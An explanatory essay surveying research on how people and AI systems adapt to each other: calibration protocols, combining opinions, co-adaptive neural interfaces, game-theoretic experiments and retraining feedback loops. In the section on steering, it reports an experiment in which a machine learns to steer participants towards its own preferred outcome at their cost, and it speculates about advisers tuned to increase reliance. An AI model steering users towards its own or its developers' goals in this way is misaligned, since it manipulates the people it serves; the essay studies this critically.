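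The exchange is fragile, because each side has to read the other's numbers correctly. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker whose confidence is too strong or too weak and who also leans towards the last number they heard. If p is the honest estimate and q is the number just heard, the speaker reports

0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5)

where c scales the speaker's confidence and λ sets how far they lean. An honest speaker has c = 1 and λ = 0. With c = 0.6 and λ = 1, the doctor who believes 55% after hearing 70% will say 73%. The model expects either 55% or 85%, takes 73% for the nearer of the two, and gets her observation backwards. It then reads C backwards as well and announces 95%, when the right answer is 45%.

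The remedy is to learn from past cases how the speaker's reports compare with actual outcomes. If 55% of patients were ill when this doctor said 73% after hearing 70%, the model can treat her 73% as 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the honest estimate in their example, as long as different honest estimates lead to different reports.

Another experiment, with no human participants, tested the method on pairs of language models that each saw a different view of the same maze and had to choose a move together. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking for their preferred move. Using past results to correct the probabilities improved the choices for every model tested. So the benefit came from calibration, and more detailed messages alone weren't enough.

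### Agreeing without sharing what each side knows

Two sides can agree and be calibrated without using most of what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. In medical terms, a patient is ill when exactly one of two signs is present. Each sign is present half the time, independently of the other. The model sees only whether the first sign is present, and the doctor sees only whether the second is. Each predicts a 50% chance of illness, so they agree in the first round, and both are perfectly calibrated. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known for certain whether the patient was ill.

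A doctor who repeats a calibrated model's number passes the test of conversation calibration, because 70% of the cases in which both estimates are 70% will turn out positive. The protocol then ends at once, without using her own observations. The final estimates are guaranteed to be at least as good as her first reply, but she gives that reply after seeing the model's number, so they could still be worse than the estimates she would have made alone.

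*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina and colleagues) closes this gap with a stricter condition called no conversation swap regret. For example, in the cases where the model said 70% and the doctor replied 70%, her reply must predict the outcomes at least as well as any rule, from an agreed set, that uses what she can see. If grey skin would have separated the sick from the healthy in those cases, a doctor who replied 70% to all of them does not meet the condition.

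When both sides pass, they do as well as the best rule in a set that uses both sides' information, provided the sets meet a further condition. Wherever a joint rule can beat a constant guess, at least one side must have a rule of its own that also beats it, if only slightly. Linear rules meet this condition because if a weighted sum of the doctor's and the model's observations predicts illness, at least one of the two parts must have some predictive value by itself. The condition fails for the pair of signs, since neither sign is useful without the other.

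This is a strong result for people who never exchange their data, and it needs no common prior. But the guarantee covers only the chosen rules. A doctor's best insight may well be that a symptom means one thing in some patients and the opposite in others, which linear rules can't express.

### Why two calibrated opinions don't simply add up

A hospital might prefer to skip the conversation and combine the first two numbers by a formula. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that the resulting decisions can be less accurate than either party's own. Their theorem covers any fixed rule that takes calibrated probabilities from two or more parties and returns a yes or a no. To never be less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like, such a rule must in effect always follow the same party.

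The following 200 patients show how averaging can fail:

| Model says | Doctor says | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 120 | 120 |
| 80% | 40% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 |

The model and the doctor are both calibrated. The model assigns an 80% chance of illness to 150 patients, of whom 120 are ill, and a 40% chance to 50 patients, of whom 20 are ill. The doctor's totals are the same, but the two disagree about 60 patients. Either of them alone would be right about 150 patients. Averaging their estimates gives 60% for each disputed patient, so all 60 are classified as ill although none of them is, and only 120 patients are classified correctly. Following whichever party is more confident gives the same result.

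Anyone who had seen the table could get all 200 right. Each calibrated party knows how often its own 80% is correct, but not how often it is correct when the other party says 40%. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the agreement protocols, in which both sides learn from past cases what each pair of numbers means. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods rely on either such learning or errors that are independent of each other. The usual arrangement, in which a person sees a probability and then decides, guarantees neither.

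The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated party that says exactly 0% or 100% is never wrong, so the others can safely defer to it. A hospital could therefore let doctors decide and let the model overrule them only when it is certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the model may not be right 95% of the time when the doctors disagree with it.

The theorem shows only that averaging isn't guaranteed to work. It will fail for some set of patients, but that set may look nothing like a real hospital's. In practice, my table would describe an odd clinic where disagreement itself is a sign of health.

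Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, studied two common methods that learn from past cases. The first combines the model's probabilities with the person's answer, but that answer leaves out how likely the person thought it was to be right. A doctor may know that one kind of patient is ill 60% of the time and another kind 90% of the time, but the system receives only "ill" for both. The researchers proved that the combined estimate generally stays calibrated for the groups of cases that the model distinguishes, but not for the groups that the person distinguishes. In a simulation, the best possible combination had a calibration error of zero across the model's groups. Across the person's groups, the error was 0.09 when the person and the model had overlapping information and 0.14 when they had separate information.

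The combination can still be more accurate than either party, especially when they know different things. One popular formula multiplies the odds from the model by the odds from the person's answer, which assumes that their errors are unrelated. If both relied on the same information, the formula can count it twice. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of being ill, and a doctor also says the patient is ill. If she says this about 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the formula gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of illness. But if she and the model both relied on the same shadow on a scan, her answer may have added nothing, and the correct estimate would still be 80%.

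Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this in 28,997 classifications of images by 145 people. They adjusted an image classifier's confidence to make it better or worse calibrated, and combined each version's output with a person's answer. The best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combination, and the most accurate combination used a classifier with a calibration error of 0.22. Better calibration of the classifier did improve the result when the classifier had only a photograph of a skin lesion and a simulated person had only the lesion's position and the patient's age and sex.

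The second method is delegation, in which a system sends each case either to the model or to the person. Each stays as calibrated as before because the system doesn't combine their estimates. The difficulty is choosing who should predict, which requires information about where each is more accurate. Suppose a model is correct for 75% of a group of patients. The doctor is correct for 95% of the half she has treated for years and 50% of the half she has never met. If the system has no data on which patients she knows, it will compare the model's 75% with her average of 72.5% and send every patient to the model. With that data, it could send her the patients she knows and reach 85%. A doctor who relies more on information the system lacks has more to contribute, but it is also harder to send her the right cases.

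### Whether people meet the conditions

There seems to be no experiment showing that real people are conversation-calibrated. Collina and colleagues proved their theorems without testing them on anyone, and Shi and colleagues tested language models. Nalisnick and colleagues avoid asking the person for a probability, partly because people are usually poor at stating calibrated confidence.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Li and Steyvers's participants learned what an AI's confidence scores meant, which is part of what the protocols require, but had no evidence of their own to add. Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's confidence drifted towards the AI's, which resembles the doctor's habit of leaning on the last number she heard.

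A direct test would need a lot of data. If people round to the nearest 10%, each round has 121 possible pairs of numbers, and each common pair needs enough cases with known outcomes to compare the reply with the truth. Each person in Kovach and colleagues' experiment judged 160 faces, which would provide little more than one case per pair on average. Researchers could pool many people's answers, but one person's overconfidence might then cancel out another's underconfidence.

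In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by assuming nothing about the person. They object that agreement protocols treat the two sides as equals, even though the person is responsible for the decision and chooses when to end the conversation. In their method, the person lists the answers they consider possible, the AI replies with its own list, and both can keep discussing and revising. The method limits how often the AI drops a correct answer the person had and how often it fails to supply one the person didn't have. Users set the acceptable rate for each failure and define what counts as "having" the answer, such as listing it in the current round or in any round so far. The method then adjusts its thresholds for including an answer from case to case as the correct answers become known.

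Noorani and colleagues tested this with simulated users on medical diagnosis and with crowdworkers on visual puzzles. The failure rates stayed near their targets even as behaviour changed, and tightening or loosening the targets shifted people's accuracy in the expected direction. However, the guarantee covers only the AI's lists, so a person can still pick a wrong answer when the correct one is listed.

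## What happens when a person and a machine adapt at the same time?

When a person and a machine adapt at the same time, they can correct the same error twice. Suppose a diagnostic system gives 80% confidence to a group of diagnoses, of which 60% are right. A doctor who sees the outcomes learns to subtract 20 points. The developers see the same outcomes and recalibrate the system, lowering its confidence to 60%. The doctor still subtracts 20 points, so she acts as if the chance were 40%. If she treats only when a diagnosis is more likely right than wrong, she will stop treating these patients once the system is calibrated.

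How long the discount lasts depends on how she learns. If she goes by her last 20 cases, it will be gone after 20 new ones. If she weights all her cases equally, including the 200 she saw before the change, she will still be subtracting about 18 points after those 20. But relying on only 20 cases makes her estimate less reliable, because a share measured on so few is typically off by about 11 points through chance alone.

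The problem can last much longer if both sides keep responding to the same error. Suppose the developers don't calibrate the scores themselves but tune them until the doctor's final estimates are right, much as Vodrahalli and colleagues tuned their exaggerated advice. Let e be the number of points by which her final estimate is too high. After each round, she removes a share p of the error by changing her discount, and the developers remove a share s by changing the scores. Then

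new e = (1 − p − s) × e

A doctor who removes the whole error each time (p = 1) would estimate correctly after one round with a fixed system. If the developers also remove the whole error (s = 1), her estimates will alternate indefinitely between 20 points too high and 20 points too low. If each side removes half, the error disappears after one round. If p and s add up to more than 2, the error grows each round. The best learning speed for a fixed system can therefore work badly when the system is also learning.

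Even when the error in the doctor's final estimate disappears, the system may not be calibrated. If the system and the doctor each correct half of the original 20-point error, the system outputs 70% and the doctor subtracts 10 points. Her estimate of 60% is correct, but a new colleague who accepts the system's 70% without adjusting it will be overconfident.

### When the machine learns too fast

The clearest evidence on the speed of adaptation comes from interfaces that turn muscle signals into movement on a screen. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes an experiment in which 14 people wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target. A program called a decoder converted their muscle signals into the cursor's velocity. During each five-minute trial, people learned how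 their muscle contractions moved the cursor while the decoder adjusted to their signals, either slowly or quickly.

People tracked the target worse with the fast decoder. They also changed their muscle strategy less, according to *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article on the research blog of the telecoms company Orange. This may be because a decoder that keeps changing makes what the person has just learned out of date. But many of the best-performing brain implants use decoders that adapt quickly. Madduri suggests that users of these implants, who have more practice than the novices in this experiment, may learn at a different rate, and that designers could match each decoder's speed to its user.

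The decoder's settings also affected how the person and the decoder divided the work. Madduri added a penalty for "effort", which limited how strongly the decoder amplified the muscle signals. With a higher penalty, the decoder amplified less and people put in more effort, but the tracking error did not change significantly. As with the doctor who subtracts 10 points from 70%, the result depends on the person and the machine together, so several combinations can be equally accurate. People also had different preferences. When the decoder amplified more, some relaxed and kept the cursor at a similar speed, while others worked as hard as before and let it move faster.

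Shifting effort to the person can be useful, for example in rehabilitation. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Sam Burden, one of the study's senior researchers, suggests that an interface might draw out muscle activity that a therapist would find hard to request in words.

It's harder to establish how the people changed. The researchers estimated each person's strategy from how their muscle activity related to what was on the screen over short periods. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that a changing decoder changes the situations the person faces, which can alter the estimate even if the person's strategy stays the same.

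A person might push with a force equal to the cursor's error in centimetres, up to a maximum force of 2. When the errors are 1 or 2 cm, they push with one unit of force per centimetre. If the decoder gets worse and the errors grow to 4 cm, they push half as hard per centimetre, so their strategy seems to have changed even though it hasn't. Waggoner also proves that a strategy that does change can produce the same estimates as a fixed one.

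This objection weakens claims about what people learned, but not the finding that they tracked worse with the fast decoder, because the tracking error doesn't depend on the estimates. The same problem arises with advice. If doctors override a system less often after an update, the doctors may trust it more, or the system may give fewer answers that need overriding. Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder. Like freezing one side, this would help separate the person's response from the machine's.

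There is also a theoretical case for keeping the machine fixed. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show that, under the assumptions of their model, a user and decoder that both adapt can't outperform a user who has perfectly learned the best fixed decoder. But designers have to find that decoder in advance. When they can't predict how someone will learn, an adaptive decoder may still be the practical way to get a user and decoder that work well together.

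### Games with different goals

In the cursor task, both sides were trying to reach the same target. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when the machine has a goal of its own. They ran three experiments online, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants moved a mouse or a finger left and right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The position set a number h, from −1 to 1, and the machine chose a number m, which the screen didn't show. The height of the bar reflected the person's cost:

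person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine was trying to minimise a different cost:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person would do best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, while the machine would do best with both at 0. Neither controls both numbers, so the values they reach depend on how each responds to the other.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own action. In this game, that happens when both numbers are −0.2. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads, choosing an action with the other's response in mind. If the person leads here, both numbers end up at 0.2. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the other player, rather than to a single action, and chooses the rule so that the other player's best choice is the one the leader wants.

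The table shows the predicted outcome for each of four machine behaviors. The costs follow from the two formulas, and lower is better.

| What the machine does | Predicted outcome | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | Nash | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Adjusts its action very quickly | Stackelberg, with the person leading | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Learns how the person responds and plays the best reply | Each side correctly predicts the other's responses | 0.060 | 0.043 |
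| Adjusts its rule to lower its own cost | Reverse Stackelberg, with the machine leading | 0.096 | 0 |

The first experiment compared seven speeds of adjustment. The machine used gradient descent, repeatedly moving m in the direction that lowered its cost. At the slowest setting, m stayed at −0.2 and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, the machine matched the person's number almost immediately, because its cost is lowest when m equals h. The bar then depended only on the person's movements, and people found its lowest point near 0.2.

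Here, the machine's fast adaptation helped people, although fast adaptation had hurt them in the cursor task. This is probably because the machine always followed the same rule, so the relationship between people's movements and the bar stayed stable. The fast decoder in the cursor task kept changing the relationship between people's input and the cursor.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it by playing two trials with slightly different rules and dividing the change in the person's number by the change in its own. It then adopted the rule that would be best if the person kept responding that way. People changed how they responded, so the machine estimated again, ten times in all. Its estimates matched the theory throughout, and both sides' ways of responding moved towards the predicted equilibrium, although their actual numbers did not shift significantly.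 The change in how they responded favoured the person at the machine's expense, so a machine can learn to predict someone well and still do worse by its own measure.

### How the machine steered people

In the third experiment, which produced the most troubling result, the machine had no model of the person. It followed the rule m = L × h, where L sets how strongly it responds to the person. It tried two slightly different values of L in successive trials, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them.

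L started at 1, so the machine copied the person and the bar was shortest at h = 0.2. As L falls, the low point moves. When L reaches 5/11, the terms that reward a move to one side cancel out, and the person's cost becomes

0.096 + 0.397h²

Any movement away from 0 now makes the bar taller, so a person who wants a short bar will stay at 0. The machine's number is then also 0, the value its cost function favours.

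After ten adjustments, people's choices had moved significantly towards 0. The machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although L had not settled exactly at 5/11. The machine could steer the participants because they responded well to the bar in front of them at each stage, and someone who ignored the bar would have been harder to steer.

In theory, people's cost rose only from 0.080 to 0.096, still well below the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. But the researchers chose the two formulas, and the loss could be larger in a game where the goals conflict more. A person who understood the machine's strategy might also resist it, for example by accepting a taller bar for a while to change what the machine learns. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of people doing this, but participants had only 20 trials of 20 seconds and couldn't see the machine's number, so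 they had little chance to work out what it was doing.

These games show that a person can adapt skilfully to a machine and still end up with an outcome other than the one they would prefer. They don't test calibration, because they have no ground truth and involve no stated confidence. A similar outcome could arise if developers adjusted an adviser so that people came back to it more often. Each user might learn to use the adviser as well as its current behaviour allows, while the adjustments lead all of them to rely on it for questions they would answer better alone. Neither the user nor the adviser needs to intend this, just as the machine in the game needed only to compare its costs in two trials.

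### Steering towards the person's goal

The same kind of method can work in the person's favour. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave the person and the machine a shared cost function, ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when the person's number, h, and the machine's number, m, are both 0. Only the person could see the cost, shown as the size of a circle they had to keep small. The machine had to find the best pair of numbers from what the person did.

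Suppose the machine starts with the wrong guess that its own best number is 0.6, and the correct guess that the person's is 0. It then runs two trials:

1. It holds m at 0.6. The person does best at h = 0, which confirms the machine's guess about the person's number.
2. It follows the person at a distance, with m = h + 0.6. The person could bring m to 0 by moving to −0.6, but would then be far from 0 themselves. The smallest circle is halfway, with h at −0.3 and m at 0.3.

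The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess for its own number. Repeating the two trials halves the guess again, to 0.15, and ten rounds bring it below 0.001. The machine learns from the compromise the person makes, without the person ever stating a preference or the machine measuring the cost.

Isa and colleagues tested this with 80 people, starting the machine from eight different wrong guesses. They also tested three more groups of 20 in versions where one or both sides controlled two numbers. In every version, the machine's guesses approached the optimum, and when each side controlled one number, the guesses closely followed the simulations.

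However, the method depends on people knowing what is good for them and acting on it immediately. Participants could see the cost change as they moved, but a doctor has no such display to show whether a diagnosis is right. If she leans towards a wrong answer, a machine that learns from her choices will follow. The researchers mention AI advisers that optimise for the user's trust as a possible use. Optimising for trust would be risky, because people in several experiments trusted advice that made them less accurate. The method would better suit their other example, an exoskeleton that helps someone walk with less energy.

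### Learning to understand each other

When people talk, they have to agree on what words refer to, and they get better at it with practice. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people do this both with each other and with an AI system. Two partners looked at the same ten tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that can resemble a person in different poses. One partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out. After each turn, they saw whether they had succeeded and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 turns.

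The researchers compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. They kept data from 109 students, who weren't told whether their partner was a person. Pairs of people succeeded on 81% of turns in the first block of ten and 93% in the last. Their descriptions shrank from about 20 words to six as they settled on names such as "the ice skater". The AI pairs improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions only shrank from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of around 30 words.

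Mixed pairs learned, gaining about 16 points, compared with 12 for pairs of people, who had less room to improve. But by the end, the mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of people had on their first attempts.

In an exploratory analysis, 68% of the descriptions of the figures in human pairs were classed as analogies, compared with 5% in AI pairs, which relied instead on geometry or a mixture of geometry and analogy. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so they were adapting to it, but not in a way that leads to short, shared names.

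When partners described a figure again, they reused more words from an earlier description if it had worked than if it had failed. The only exception was when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, where the difference wasn't significant. GPT-5 did reuse successful descriptions with another copy of itself, and people reused them with GPT-5. In this respect, adjustment in the mixed pairs was closer to one-way, with the person adjusting.

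In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt telling it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. This changed a good deal:

- Messages in mixed pairs became about as short as those between people.
- GPT-5 now reused more words from descriptions that had worked.
- People rated it higher on every question, including how helpful it was and how much it adapted to them.
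- 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version.

The prompt made mixed pairs more accurate than the ordinary prompt did, but the improvement was only just statistically significant. Mixed pairs were still far less accurate than pairs of people, and they still reused fewer words from one description of a figure to the next. Since GPT-5 now wrote briefly and built on its successes, the original failure cannot be fully explained by wordiness or by a failure to build on what had worked.

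Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of one model have this from the start, which may be why they did so well. If so, near-perfect agreement between copies is weak evidence that a person would understand them. The result may also depend on the task and the model. In an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, one partner gave all the descriptions, and AI pairs got worse over time. Models newer than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 may do better with people.

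A different approach is to teach the machine people's expectations before it interacts with them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, both approaching a crossing. Players gain points for crossing first, lose points for time spent changing speed, and lose many points in a collision. In the best rounds, it became clear early on who would go first, and players yielded to whoever had the advantage in position or speed.

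The researchers turned these patterns into explicit principles and built them into AI players. In live games with people, an AI player trained this way brought the total score to nearly four times that of the baseline and 43% above that of two people playing together. When collecting the human data, the researchers had mixed up the pairings to limit how much players could learn from repeated games. The principles therefore capture what people expect of a stranger rather than what they learn about a partner. This fits the idea that a common starting point matters, although a crossing has far fewer sensible outcomes than a tangram has possible interpretations.

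### Systems built for two-way learning

Some researchers design interactions in which both the person and the machine are meant to learn. In robotics, this work goes back at least two decades. The studies that Kumar and colleagues collected include one in which 69 people carried a table with a robot, several in which people worked with a simulated waiter (10 to 37 participants), and one in which two people played a marble maze with a learning agent. The table-carrying study modelled people as having limited memory, so that their next move depends on the recent history of the interaction. In this field, "co-" sometimes means that the partners work together and sometimes that each one changes, so a study of "co-learning" may provide little evidence about whether both sides learned.

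*Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025), a thesis, describes a loop for training a classifier that infers a person's intentions from their signals. The person produces labelled examples of each intention, the classifier trains on them, and the researchers measure how well it does. The person then practises with the classifier and learns which signals it can tell apart. The researchers collect new examples, retrain the classifier and repeat the process. At first, the signals for different intentions overlap, so no classifier could separate them perfectly, but practice is supposed to make them more distinct.

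In this setting, the person adapting to the machine is an improvement, because the person decides what the right answer is. If someone learns to produce a clearer signal when they mean to open their hand, the classifier becomes more accurate and nothing is lost. Medical notes are different, because notes that suit a system better might leave out important details of the patient's illness.

In Te'eni and colleagues' reciprocal human–machine learning, experts and models give each other feedback on how to classify text. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes Fusion, a system they developed through two case studies of online forums, one on drug trafficking and one on hacker attacks. For instance, an expert might learn from the model that a slang term tends to appear in messages about drug sales, while the model learns from the expert that the term is harmless in another context.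 The researchers then ran two experiments that followed both human and machine over eight cycles of learning.

*The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier evaluation of Fusion, found that experts clearly improved the model's classifications over time. Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues later used the method to study professional hackers and report in *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* that it helps detect threats more accurately.

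Such results are weaker evidence of mutual calibration when the expert who works with the model also supplies the correct labels. Suppose a model agrees with its expert on 70 of 100 messages at first and on 90 after eight cycles. The model may have learned what the expert knows, or the expert may have adopted the model's view of 20 doubtful messages. In either case, the model's accuracy would appear to rise from 70% to 90% if it were scored against that expert's labels. Labels from other experts who have never worked with the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

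In the Gravity Spy project, volunteers sort images of noise in gravitational-wave data. A machine-learning model gives beginners the images it is most confident about and sends the ambiguous ones to experienced volunteers. According to *The future of hepatology*, a medical article that cites the project as an example for liver research, volunteers guided this way were 95% accurate and classified 228 images, while a control group was 60% accurate and classified 121. Volunteers also corrected some of the model's errors and flagged unfamiliar kinds of noise, which the project added to the model's training data.

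Part of the difference in accuracy could come from the selection of images, if the guided volunteers' scores include easy images the model chose for them. A fair comparison would give both groups the same test. But the arrangement addresses one weakness of learning from users, because the project learned both from people's agreement with the model and from cases where they noticed something the model had no category for.

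## What happens when an AI system is retrained on decisions it has influenced?

Retraining an AI system on decisions it has influenced can make people's decisions better or worse with each new version. The outcome depends mostly on whether people correct more of the system's errors than they adopt. Suppose a hospital trains a system on its doctors' diagnoses and gives the doctors its advice. A year later, the hospital trains a replacement on the diagnoses they made with that advice. This is a retraining loop. The hospital will probably judge the replacement by how often it matches the doctors, because establishing every patient's true diagnosis would be too expensive. If the advice misled the doctors, the replacement will learn their new mistakes, and matching those mistakes will raise its score.

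*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) models where such a loop ends up. The model needs only one curve, which relates the quality of a system to the quality of the decisions people make with its help. It assumes that each new system copies the latest decisions perfectly, so it is exactly as good as they were. The quality of the decisions people make with the first system is therefore the quality of the second system, and reading the curve at that value gives the quality of the next decisions. The process settles at a stable point, where people do exactly as well as the system that advises them.

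Quality rises to a stable point if people improve on every system they use, and falls to one if they do worse than every system. The direction can also depend on the starting point. For example, doctors might be 70% accurate with a system that is 70% accurate, and gain or lose 1.5 points for each point the system gains or loses. Starting with a system at 72%, the accuracy of their decisions would rise to 73%, then 74.5% and about 77%. Starting with one at 68%, it would fall to 67%, then 65.5% and about 63%. The hospital couldn't tell whether accuracy was rising or falling, because the new system would match the doctors perfectly either way.

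### Several rounds with a knapsack

To estimate the curve for a real task, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people to solve knapsack problems. They analysed the results of 1,289, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Participants had three minutes per problem to choose the most valuable set they could from 18 items of different weights and values, without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers scored each answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. Some participants worked alone, while others saw a solution from one of six neural networks, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

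People working alone scored 90.9%. Those with the worst network scored 89.4%, and those with the best scored 92.6%. A difference of 20 points between the networks therefore changed people's results by only about 3 points. Drawing a straight line between these two results gives a rough version of the curve, which is enough to trace the loop:

| Round | System's score | People's score with its help |
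|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

Only the first row comes directly from the experiment. Sühr and colleagues put the stable point at around 92%, the score of their best network, because people improved on that network's score by too little to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the gain comes in the first round, since people were doing most of the work themselves. A company could start with a system much worse than its staff and still end up with slightly better results than the staff achieve alone.

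But if the same curve continued beyond the range the researchers tested, retraining would make a very good system worse. People who saw perfect solutions would submit answers worth about 94%, and the next system would be trained on those answers. This is plausible, because participants sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the network's, even though the screen showed both values. Money didn't seem to make people more careful, since bonuses of up to 20 pence per percentage point didn't detectably improve the answers of people working alone.

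Automatically keeping the more valuable of the two solutions would have raised the stable point. A hospital can't do this with diagnoses, because no screen shows the value of each one.

The researchers didn't retrain any network between rounds. They trained all six on perfect solutions, partly to save money, and tested them on separate groups of people. A network trained on people's own packing would learn whatever bad habits they share, and the next group might not notice errors that they would have made themselves. These networks' errors didn't come from people, so they may have been easier to correct. Nobody worked with one version and then its successor, so the experiment can't show how habits formed with one version would affect the next.

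The researchers checked afterwards that networks trained on participants' answers would cover the range of scores tested. The advice was therefore of realistic quality, but it may not have contained realistic kinds of error.

### A small bias that grew

In the first experiment in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, a neural network trained on people's answers was more biased than the people were. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sad, but people called 53% of all the arrays sad. The network trained on these 5,000 answers called 65% of new arrays sad.

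Fifty new people then did the task. When they judged 150 arrays alone, they called 50% of them sad. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. By the last 50 arrays, they were calling 61% sad before they saw the network's answer, so they had learned its bias and were not just deferring to its answers.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were so noisy, with only 63% correct. In an extreme case where the answers had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them were still "sad", a network trained to match as many answers as possible would do best by labeling every face "sad". The researchers tested this explanation by training the network on different sets of answers. In the table, bias is the share of "sad" answers minus 50%, in percentage points.

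| Training answers | Their accuracy | Their bias | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| From people | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The network trained on people's answers was more accurate than the people, at 66% compared with 63%. It recognised about 81% of the sad arrays, compared with people's 66% or so, but it also called about 49% of the happy arrays sad, when people had done so for about 40%. Developers who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the growing bias.

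The form of the advice probably mattered too. If the network had learned from the random answers to state a probability, it would have given every array a 53% chance of being called sad, which would have passed on the bias without enlarging it. Turning that probability into a verdict raises 53% to 100%. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether people would have learned less bias from probabilities.

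### People in place of the network

The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. Another 50 people studied 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays each. They called 55% of the new arrays sad, which was not significantly more than the first group did. A further group called 51% of arrays sad when they worked alone and 51% when they worked with these people's answers.

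People's beliefs about the source of the advice also affected their answers. When the researchers labeled the network's answers as another person's, the share of arrays that people called sad rose only to 55% by the last block. It also rose to 55% when they labeled human answers as an AI's, although human answers had no such effect when labeled correctly. When people disagreed with a human answer, they changed their own 32% of the time if they thought it came from an AI, and 11% of the time if they knew it came from a person.

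An accurate AI improved people's judgement. In a separate experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One always gave the correct percentage. While people worked with it, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points at the start to 13.5. Another gave answers that were about 25 points too high on average, and people's own estimates went from being 0.6 points too high on average to 2.7 points too high. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers' measures showed that both had influenced them equally.

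The researchers had programmed the accurate algorithm with the correct answers, so working with it was much like getting feedback. The result shows that people can learn from a good adviser, but not that a retraining loop would produce one.

Advice can also push against a bias that people already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, who chose character traits that matched their first impressions of strangers' faces. Advice that followed gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, but people took it up less readily. The researchers designed the advice themselves, and it didn't change in response to people's choices.

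In their face experiment, Glickman and Sharot trained a network on one group's answers and gave its advice to a different group. They did not then train a second network on the second group's answers. By the last block, those answers had nearly four times the bias of the first group's, so a second network could well have been more biased than the first. But people tended to lose their bias when they practised alone. The first group called 57% of arrays sad in their first block and 52% after that. Time away from the AI might therefore slow the feedback loop, but the researchers did not measure how long the learned bias lasts.

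### Why one process improves and another gets worse

People's own contribution was much larger in the knapsack task. They had three minutes for each problem and could see what their solution was worth. In the face task, they had half a second and no number to check. This may be why the knapsack results followed the system so loosely, changing by 3 points when the system changed by 20. In the face task, a network with a bias of 15 points moved people's own judgements by about 11. (The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since one is the overall quality of people's final answers and the other is an error in one direction, before they saw the advice.)

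The effect of retraining also depends on whether people make the same errors. A system trained on diagnoses from 50 doctors can average out most of their mistakes if each doctor makes different ones, but not if they all tend to miss the same disease. A retraining loop could therefore make the system better at ordinary cases and worse at that disease.

The face experiment measured what was lost and gained in copying, whereas the knapsack model assumed perfect copying. A real loop based on knapsack solutions might also amplify a shared habit, which would put its stable point below 92%.

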